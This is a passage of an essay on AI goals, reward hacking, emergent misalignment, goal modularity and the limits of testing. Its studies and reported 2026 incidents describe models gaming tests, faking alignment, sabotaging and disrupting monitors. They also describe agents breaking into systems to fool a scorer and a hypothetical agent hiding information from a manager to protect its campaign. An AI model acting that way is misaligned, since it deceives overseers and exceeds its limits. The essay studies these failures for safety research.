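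These results closely resemble what happens with evolved proxies. The agents did badly by their own training objective because heading for the usual place had earned as much reward in training as heading for the coin or the cheese. But developers can train an agent on situations it will meet later, whereas natural selection could not expose our ancestors to supermarkets in advance. When the developers put the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels, the agent became more likely to go and get it.

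CoinRun agents also learned everything from the game. They had never read that people value coins, or that a player is supposed to collect them. Language models have this background knowledge, so the CoinRun result is better evidence that proxies can arise than that they will arise in language models.

### What models learn when cheating pays

More recent experiments mostly concern reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. A programming agent might tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program. Because the agent scores very well by doing this, the flaw is in the stated objective, whereas in CoinRun the agent learned a proxy for the objective. An agent that earns reward by cheating may also learn other things besides how to cheat.

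In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of this possibility. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training in which those methods worked. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that the model learned to cheat and then misbehaved consistently in unrelated tests. It faked agreement with its training, cooperated with malicious people and committed sabotage. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because the bad behaviour spreads well beyond the behaviour that earned reward.

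Anthropic found three ways to counter the general disobedience that can develop when a model learns to cheat during training. Developers could stop the cheating, add more varied safety training, or use "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that it is allowed to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheats and earns reward for it, but it is no longer disobeying anyone, so the reward is less likely to make it disobedient in general. What a language model learns from a reward seems to depend partly on how it interprets the rewarded behaviour. Inoculation prompting has no obvious counterpart in natural selection.

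Later studies have found less of this spread. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They used programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent of them, and left three ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. In one version, the instructions described these methods and asked the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat in most runs.

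In another version, the models learned about the methods only from about 70,000 artificial documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. The two Olmo models learned to cheat from these, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the cheating Olmo models misbehaved in several other tests. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| | Overall | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | General questions |
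|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo 7B, run 1** | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 2.5% |
| **Olmo 7B, run 2** | 10.0% | 39% | 10% | 3.5% |
| **Olmo 32B, run 1** | 6.3% | 25% | 9% | 2.1% |
| **Olmo 32B, run 2** | 5.7% | 15% | 15% | 2.7% |

One model would frame a colleague 65 per cent of the time but gave bad answers to only 2.5 per cent of the general questions, so it had not become broadly malicious. Golechha and colleagues also gave the models the same training with the cheats disabled. The smaller Olmo model still became slightly more prone to misbehave, so cheating explains its results less clearly than it explains the larger model's.

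Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let the models discover for themselves how to cheat. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of programming tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. They also cheated more often in new settings, including a chess match against a strong program, but showed almost no wider misbehaviour. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a warning that cheating was profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable. The models cheated less for a short time and then went back to cheating, but their behaviour still did not worsen in other ways.

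Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that these models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general desire for reward. Models with such a desire should have looked for reward wherever they could find it. In one maze task, a model could have found the file that determined its reward and exploited a flaw in it, but it rarely looked. The researchers allow that longer or better training might have produced a more general motive.

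The artificial documents may have caused the different results by teaching models to associate cheating with bad character. Golechha and colleagues provide some support for this, since the documents made two of their four models misbehave more even before any reinforcement learning. But some models also misbehaved more after learning to cheat without the documents, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of model probably matters too. GPT-OSS 120B is the only model that both teams tested, and Golechha and colleagues also found that learning to cheat without the documents hardly made it misbehave more.

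OpenAI has reported a similar finding. A comment on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* quotes the company as finding that its models never adopted the persona of a villain when they took misaligned actions. Cheating can therefore become a habit without changing a model's character, though Anthropic's study shows that we cannot count on this.

### What the agents wanted in the 2026 incidents

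Two investigations in 2026 examined what much more capable systems were trying to achieve when they broke into other organisations' computers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent a team to OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. One investigator, Ajeya Cotra, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find agents stealing the answers to a cybersecurity exercise.

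*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and hoped to learn how to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and for about 60 this was the main motive. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully.

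OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents had obtained their answers, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. They were pursuing a high score based on a mistaken idea of how the scorer worked. This looks more like exploiting a badly stated objective than like running past the coin, because their plan would have raised their score if they had been right about the scorer and had fooled it.

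It is also closer than ordinary cheating to the reward-seeking that Turner doubts will arise, because the agents were trying to deceive the process that scored them. But Turner's test is whether a system that had to choose between getting reward and completing the task would reliably choose the reward. Many of these agents did not face that choice, because their tasks were impossible to complete as intended.

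A desire for a high score cannot explain everything they did. Helping other agents was a motive for 21 of the 100. Some agents risked failing their own task to learn something useful to the group. Such help looks more like a proxy, because it could lower the helper's score. The agents may have learned to cooperate from human writing, or from earlier training that rewarded cooperation. Copies of one model also share their parameters, so training could in principle favour help between them, much as natural selection favours help between relatives. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so these explanations are guesses.

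In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish the exercise. It found no evidence that they had any goal beyond their assigned task.

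The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief was therefore probably not the main reason for its behaviour. Golechha and colleagues found models that cheated while describing an honest attempt in their written reasoning. Both results call for caution about METR's figures, which depend on what agents wrote.

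An objective that rewards finishing an exercise but not restraint could produce this kind of recklessness. But Anthropic searched the training for a cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. The bias appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks did not directly reward it. More training aimed at good behaviour reduced it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, a larger change than evolved motives usually undergo in one generation.

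### What each position predicted

Zador and LeCun expected AI systems to lack a drive for dominance or survival unless people built one in. The motives in these incidents mostly fit that prediction, since the agents were trying to pass an exercise, and some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs early to help others. The incidents fit less well with LeCun's confidence that sensible people would not give powerful systems objectives without adequate safeguards.

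Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents would seek whatever helps them achieve their goals, whatever those goals are. Of the 100 agents in METR's sample, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, often without a clear idea of how they would use them. This largely matches that prediction, known as instrumental convergence, and the agents did not need ambitious final goals to behave this way.

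Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that training would produce goals nobody intended, and it has. But they also expected these goals to be hard to foresee, just as someone studying our ancestors' diet would have struggled to foresee ice cream. Most of what researchers have found so far is less strange. Someone who knew that developers reward models for passing tests might well have guessed that the models would try to pass them by any means available. The *AI Goals Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario about future AI, listed a desire for high scores among the possible results of training, along with proxies and a desire for power or resources. The agents' willingness to make sacrifices for one another was harder to foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares could also reply that strange goals will become visible only when systems have more options.

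Hendrycks predicted that competition would favour agents that break rules without getting caught. In the experiments on cheating, training favoured such agents within a single company, without market competition between AI systems. The experiments did not test whether customers and rival companies would then spread them.

A goal that nobody intended is not necessarily dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such goals to hunger, which natural selection made very powerful but which people can now satisfy easily. Hunger becomes a threat to others mainly when stealing is the best way to get food. An AI system that wants a high score is similarly easy to satisfy, because developers can give it one. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, wanted to pass exercises that many of them could not pass honestly. Giving a system what it wants would not work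 if it wanted influence for an open-ended aim of its own, since it could always use more.

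## Modularity: whether goals can be separated from abilities

If an AI system acquires a goal that nobody intended, its developers would like to replace that goal and keep everything else the system has learned. This would be easy if the goal were stored separately, like the destination in a car's navigation system, which a driver can change without changing the map. But if the same parameters hold the system's goals, knowledge and skills, changing its goals could damage its skills, and training it in a new skill could change its goals.

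Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't settle which of these is true, because it is about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, not whether anyone can change only the goals of an existing agent.

Many living things have parts that biologists can change separately. The online article *Evolution of Modularity* describes bacteria that follow a different chemical after researchers swap their receptor circuits. This comes close to replacing a goal, since the bacteria still swim but head for something else. Natural selection has no foresight, so it could not have favoured separable parts merely because they would be easier to change later. Researchers have therefore looked for other reasons they evolved.

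### Why evolution produces separable parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) compares two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. He therefore loses only a few minutes' work when a customer calls.

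Suppose each man has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus then finishes a watch in only about 43 of every million attempts (0.99<sup>1,000</sup>). Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but he finishes an assembly at the first attempt nine times out of ten. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora. This is too high, because it leaves out most of the time Hora spends on assemblies he finishes without interruption. On average, Tempus has to add a part about 2.3 million times per watch and Hora about 1,170 times, so the ratio is nearer 2,000.

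Simon did not take the numbers literally, but he concluded that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms. This is a good reason to expect evolution to build in stages. It is a weaker reason to expect that anyone could later replace one part without disturbing the rest, because Hora's subassemblies might fit only one design of watch. Stable stages also matter less in AI training, because developers can return to a saved copy of the whole network, as K2-Horizon's developers did.

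In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed an explanation that has more to do with goals. They simulated the evolution of logic circuits and small neural networks, and repeatedly switched between goals that combined the same subproblems in different ways. A circuit might first have to compute whether X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W, and later whether X differs from Y *or* Z differs from W. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, networks under these conditions evolved a module for each subproblem, and when the goal changed, evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules. With a constant goal, even a network that started out modular soon lost its modularity, because extra connections between its modules raised its fitness.

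Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, doubted that natural environments change often enough, and in the right way, to explain all the modularity in living things. They tested a simpler explanation, that modularity evolves because connections use resources. A nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and long fibres delay signals.

Clune and colleagues simulated networks that had a retina of eight pixels and had to report whether a certain kind of pattern was present on both the left and the right. In 50 trials, selection favoured accuracy alone. In another 50, it also favoured short connections, although length counted only a quarter of the time. They measured modularity by comparing the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. They also took networks that had mastered the task and had them report instead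 whether there was a pattern on either side.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and short connections |
|---|---|---|
| **Modularity score after 25,000 generations** | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| **Trials that produced separate modules for left and right** | None | 56% |
| **Generations needed to go from "both" to "either"** | 65 | 3 |
| **Generations needed to go from "either" to "both"** | 222.5 | 12 |

The networks with short connections were also slightly more accurate. When Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each level of modularity, they found perfect scores among both modular and non-modular networks. Selection for accuracy alone would therefore not favor modular ones. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that the same pressure for short connections also arranges modules into a hierarchy, which makes networks adapt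 even faster.

Ordinary gradient descent lacks most of these pressures. It improves a fixed objective and usually doesn't penalize the network for using connections. Pretraining may have a little of the effect that Kashtan and Alon found, because the same subproblems recur in different combinations. Arithmetic, for example, appears in both recipes and physics. But their networks were tiny, so we can't infer from the simulations how strong this effect is in a language model.

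### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that behave almost identically but differ greatly inside. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture, computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents of the next set. They did not have to aim for any particular picture, but one line of descent led to a skull. The researchers gave the second network the same layout and random starting weights, then used gradient descent to train it to draw the same skull.

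In the bred network, the two halves of the picture match from an early layer onward. Changing one weight opens the skull's mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the halves match only in the final layer, and changing a single weight distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network fractured, because it handles one regularity in several places, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others.

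Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding that evolution produces tidy networks and gradient descent produces tangled ones. In an earlier experiment, researchers used Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm to reproduce its pictures as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. Aiming at a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical before they looked like faces, so later generations could build on that symmetry. But people bred the skull by choosing the parents, and people like symmetry, so natural selection might not have organised it so well.

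Kumar and colleagues see signs of the same disorder in language models. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but got the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but the researchers acknowledge that we can't tell from its answers whether it had a single procedure for adding or enough separate ones to cover more cases.

The difference between tidy and tangled networks matters when developers retrain them. Suppose a network computes how far a number is from zero, so that its graph is a V. A tidy network can use one weight for the slope of both arms. If developers retrain it on positive numbers alone, to make the right arm steeper, the left arm becomes steeper too and the graph is still a V. In a tangled network, the same retraining is likely to bend the left arm out of shape. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*,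 Lehman and Stanley (2026) worked with the V and with pictures such as the skull, repeatedly retraining networks on part of the input, first towards a variation and then back again. The tidy networks kept the rest of the pattern much better. But retraining could break even a tidy network if the change was too large or did not suit how the network was organised.

Even in a modular network, a change to one part spreads to everything that depends on that part. If a single part of an AI system governed honesty, training the system on honest bookkeeping could make it more honest about everything, and training it on fraud could make it less honest.

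### When a narrow lesson changes a model's character

Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how a model trained this way starts to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. Betley's team found such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The experiment was the original case of emergent misalignment, which Anthropic later found in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks.

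Nadaf sets out two kinds of explanation. The first is that flawed code is evidence about the sort of author who writes it, so training on it shifts the model's representation of the author it is imitating. The model uses this representation for every subject, so its behaviour changes everywhere. The second is that the parameter changes that help to produce bad code also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. The model resembles the tidy skull, with one part that governs character, if the first explanation is right, and the tangled skull if the second is.

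Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found evidence for the first in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Rewarding a model for bad advice also produced the effect, even though a reward carries much less information than a written example. This suggests the model already had a bad character available and training only had to select it.

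To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues examined the model's activations, the numbers that its units produce as it processes text. They used a second network to break these down into 2.1 million features, each a direction in the space of possible activations. One feature, which normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, became more active in all the misaligned models. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the ordinary GPT-4o made it misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes similar experiments on four openly available models, in which adding single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The web pages that best matched these features included stories about villains and domination.

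The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Retraining on 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and retraining on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. Its general misalignment had been corrected more fully than its tendency to write insecure code, so the two were at least partly separate.

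Nadaf's own experiment shows a closer connection between them. Even before any harmful training, an open model with 14 billion parameters had a small set of directions that distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones in four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine. Blocking these directions while the model trained on bad advice cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. Without the block, the model seems to have learned to be reckless about one subject by becoming reckless in general. Editing the weights after training did not remove the tendency.

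Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to separate the narrow lesson from the broad one by changing how fast the model learned at different stages. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites other work that similarly concluded that broad misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment.

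Some researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers corrected for length, models could switch between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on who judges the answers, and that the usual test can count a general loss of ability as misalignment. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the difference that first made the finding striking. Models trained on code labelled as educational misbehaved in 4.5 to 8 per cent of their answers, against 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for models trained on the same code without that label.

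These doubts apply more to the rates than to the experiments on single features. Lost ability or lenient judges alone would hardly explain why adding one direction produces misalignment and subtracting the same direction removes it. Models therefore seem to have something like a shared control for character. Learning a bad habit does not always change that control, though, since several of the models that learned to cheat showed almost no wider misbehaviour.

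### Changing character and keeping ability

Developers can also use such directions to hold a model's character steady. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three open models to play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the models' usual helpful assistant. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and bards and ghosts at the other. The researchers then used a simple rule to stop a model from moving too far from the assistant's end:

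h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the set of activations in one layer, and v is the direction that points towards the assistant. ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie along that direction, and τ is the minimum allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 2, the rule adds 3v to h, but if it is 7, the rule does nothing.

Lu and colleagues applied the rule to two of the models and tested them with prompts meant to talk them into harmful roles. The rule cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. This is strong evidence that developers can change some of a model's character without reducing its abilities.

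Nobody designed this direction, however. It probably came from human writing, because the researchers found it in models that had only been through pretraining, where it favoured human helpers such as consultants and coaches. It also measures how closely a character resembles the assistant, not how good the character is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. The models also drifted away from the assistant in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, even when nobody was trying to mislead them. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to their usual character.

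A model's character also differs from its goals, since a model can be polite, careful and willing to refuse harmful requests while working towards an aim its developers would reject. The tests covered only single answers and conversations, so they don't show whether a similar rule could replace the goal an agent pursues over weeks of work.

### Dividing the work between models

Developers can also keep goals apart from abilities by dividing a task between several models. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler proposes an arrangement modelled on human organisations. Some models draw up alternative plans, and people choose between them. Other models carry out the chosen plan with limited authority and resources, and others check the results. Each model can be highly capable, but none needs a goal for the whole project or a lasting self, and people change the goal by choosing a different plan.

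Long-running agents make this separation harder to maintain. Suppose a company asks an AI system to run a sales campaign for a year. No single run of a model lasts more than a few hours, but each run reads the notes left by earlier runs, continues their plans and adds its own notes, so the aim outlasts each run. If one run records that a manager tends to cancel campaigns, a later run could try to keep information from that manager. The whole system would then have an instrumental reason to protect itself, whether or not it had a unified self. Drexler is probably right that a desire for self-preservation doesn't help with such a task, but a lasting aim is very useful, and customers will pay for it.

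The separate models may also have too much in common to check one another. Suppose three models each miss a certain kind of sabotage 5 per cent of the time. All three will miss it only once in 8,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but could miss it once in 20 if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. Training that changes the model's character would also change every copy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran separately, but some put their own tasks at risk to help the others.

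However, a goal in written notes is much easier to replace than one in a network's parameters. People can read the notes, delete a plan and write in a new goal without affecting what the model knows. But the model's training still influences how it interprets the new goal and whether it accepts the change.

Ordinary software is modular because programmers decide which parts of a program can affect which others, and the computer enforces those boundaries. Developers can still rely on this for what they build around a model, such as its written instructions, tool access and output filters, but not for its parameters, because an update meant to teach one thing can change any of them. Researchers have found useful controls for a model's character, but these are by-products of training, and a few thousand bad examples can shift them. Anyone who argues that AI will be safe because engineers can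 swap its goals like any other component therefore needs evidence that the particular model's goals can be separated from its abilities.

Developers might be able to train for separability, for example by varying a model's goals or penalising connections, as in the evolutionary simulations. Lehman and Stanley took a more direct approach, training new networks to copy both the output and the internal organisation of tidy ones. The new networks forgot less when retrained. But this method requires a tidy network to copy, and theirs were either designed by hand or produced by people selectively breeding pictures. Researchers do not yet know how to make a tidy network with the abilities of a large language model.

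## Feedback: what designers can see and correct

Even if developers cannot neatly swap one goal for another, they can watch what an AI system does, retrain it and check whether it has improved. Natural selection could not do this. Many people who expect AI development to go better than human evolution rely on this difference, because developers can fix a bad goal if they notice it in time.

### What each process learns from a result

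Suppose a fox has keen hearing and a weak jaw, and raises four cubs while its neighbours raise three. The extra cub is the only feedback from the fox's whole life, and it doesn't show whether the hearing helped, the jaw did harm, or the fox just happened to live near plenty of voles. Selection can separate the effects of the two traits only over many generations, as sexual reproduction combines them in some foxes and not in others. It also can't favour a thick coat in anticipation of an ice age. If a useful variant dies out, it can return only if the same mutation happens again.

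Natural selection takes generations to separate helpful changes from harmful ones, while gradient descent can do so at each training step. But the gradient describes only how small changes would affect results on the current batch of examples. It cannot distinguish an honest system from a flatterer that gives the same answers to those examples, and it contains no information about what the system will do after release.

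Developers can write a test for a situation that has not arisen yet, or train two copies of a system with one difference to find out what caused a fault. They can also go back to an earlier copy, or adopt a method that worked for a competitor. How much these methods help depends on whether a bad goal affects anything the developers measure.

### Breeding as a closer comparison

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because people can deliberately shape AI training. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he imagines people breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He thinks this would quite likely produce friendly, corrigible humans, at least across the range of human behaviour we know today. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully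 ran the programme throughout, he thinks it might not break down until humans were far more capable than they are now.

Boudry and Friederich also compare AI to domesticated animals, but mainly to argue that AI systems are not under natural selection. Christiano asks how long good behaviour would last as ability rises, and answers only tentatively. In the same essay, he writes that there is "a good chance" that powerful AI systems would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity.

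Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that people must get AI's goals right the first time a failure would be irreversible. They disagree about how much people can learn before then. Christiano expects experiments and smaller failures to teach researchers a lot, including about AI systems that behave well in order to deceive their developers. But companies can build valuable products without solving the problem, so their failures may not force them to solve it until it is too late. Christiano thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists.

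### The Siberian foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes only for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment after Belyaev's death, described its first 40 years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. Foxes that fled or bit got the lowest grade. In later years, only 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females went on to breed. The team did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that any change would come from their genes. The University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project* adds that experiments in which researchers moved newborn pups and embryos between mothers confirmed a genetic basis for tameness.

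By the sixth generation, a few foxes whimpered for attention and licked people, as dogs do, so the team added a higher grade, the "domesticated elite". Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* reports that 2 per cent of that generation were in this grade. The share rose to 18 per cent by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations. Several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days at a time, and all came back.

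This supports Christiano's comparison. The breeders used a simple behavioural test and did not know which genes they were selecting, yet they changed the foxes' disposition within a few decades. But they got only what they tested for. Pups eager to please people snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for a handler's attention. Even after more than 30 generations of strict selection, at least a fifth of the foxes fell short of the top grade.

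Other traits that the breeders had not chosen also became more common. Darwin had described a similar effect in farm animals. He used the term "unconscious selection" for cases in which breeders preserve some traits on purpose and others along with them (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026, *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*). Belyaev thought that genes for tameness also regulate hormones and early development, so selecting for tameness would change many other traits. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' levels of certain stress hormones had fallen to slightly more than half those of other farm foxes.

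If Belyaev was right, the foxes are a warning to AI developers that selecting for one trait can bring others with it, much as training on insecure code changed the character of some language models. But Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, question how much of the change came from selecting for tameness. They collected these figures from the experiment's published records:

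| | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| **White patches** | 12% | 1% |
| **Curled tail** | 9% | 1% |
| **Brown mottling** | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| **Ears slow to stand up** | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The first two differences are large, but chance could have produced them because both populations descended from few animals. Lord and colleagues also found no evidence that the tamer individuals among the selected foxes were more likely to have these traits.

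Their main criticism is that the experiment did not begin with wild foxes. Belyaev's 130 founders descended from foxes on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred them since the late nineteenth century. A 1922 photograph shows a fur promoter there holding a fox in his arms, and some of the Canadian foxes already had white patches or floppy ears. Trut acknowledged that the founders were tamer than wild foxes, but popular accounts often leave this out. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, describes them as "what amounted to a population of wild foxes". *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports the critics. It found, from small samples, that the skulls of the two farmed groups were more like each other than like those of wild foxes.

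The criticism weakens the warning about side effects more than it weakens the evidence that breeding works. But it does narrow that evidence to showing that selection quickly strengthened a disposition some foxes already had. When Belyaev tried the same with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and the experiment ended.

Language models may be more like the foxes than the otters in this respect, because pretraining on human writing gives them helpful characters to start from. But the breeders were not also trying to make the foxes cleverer, and a fox could not work out that a hand in its cage was part of a test and that its reaction affected its chance of breeding.

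### Failures too rare to find by testing

The breeders could judge a fox by how it behaved because they cared about how foxes usually behave. But a single failure by an AI system could matter enormously, so Müller and colleagues worry about judging these systems only by their behaviour.

Boudry regards this as a return to older kinds of engineering, in which people selected what worked without fully understanding why. They could cope with rare failures partly because each one did limited damage. If one dog in 10,000 attacks a child, its owner can stop breeding from it and the other dogs are no more dangerous than before, whereas a flaw that a language model shows once in 10,000 tasks is present in every copy.

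The number of tests needed to rule out a rare failure is easy to calculate. Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing catastrophically on each task, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a million, developers need enough clean trials that a system with that failure rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

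(1 − 0.000001)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999999 ≈ 3 million.

For small p, the answer is always about 3/p. The table shows what different numbers of clean trials can rule out.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they rule out | Failures at that rate in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **300** | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| **3,000** | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **300,000** | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
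| **3 million** | 1 in a million | 10 |

If each trial takes an agent an hour, 1,000 copies working around the clock would need about four months to complete 3 million trials. If one trial failed, developers would need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no other failures, to reach the same confidence. They would also have to start again whenever they retrained the model, since its failure rate might have changed.

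This calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A capable system may recognise some tests and behave better in them. Suppose it recognises 99 tests in every 100 and never fails one that it recognises. Only 30,000 of 3 million trials without a failure would then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, but not one in a million. Developers would probably not know which 30,000 trials to count. Natural selection does not have this problem, because organisms are not tested separately from their ordinary lives.

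However, developers can look for the situations most likely to provoke a failure instead of choosing their trials at random, and a single failure may show them what to fix. Natural selection cannot search this way. But if developers search and find nothing, they still don't know the failure rate, because they may have looked in the wrong places.

### Looking for hidden goals inside a model

Developers could avoid some of these limits if they could read a system's goals directly. In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Samuel Marks tested whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden goal. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed automated scorers preferred, and to conceal this aim. Four other teams, who did not know the aim, then investigated the model. Three of them found it by combining tests of the model's behaviour with searches of its training data and analysis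 of its activations. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

No fox breeder could have examined an animal in this way, so the result is good evidence that access to a model's interior and training data helps. The auditors had an advantage, though, because the researchers had planted the aim, partly through documents that the successful teams could search. A goal that arose by accident might not appear in any such documents, and the directions in a model's activations that reflect its character might not reveal it either.

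### AI agents that correct other AI systems

Once developers can measure a fault, AI may be able to do much of the work of correcting it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and reward hacking. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results.

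The agents saw their scores on three to five tests of each fault, but not the test questions. Each score was the share of the possible improvement over the original model that the new method achieved. If a method raised a model's result from 60 to 80 per cent, it had closed half the gap to a perfect result. Chen and colleagues then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

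The agents reduced all ten faults. Their leading methods also improved the models' scores on another test that the agents didn't know about. The methods Chen and colleagues tried on larger models still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. When the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

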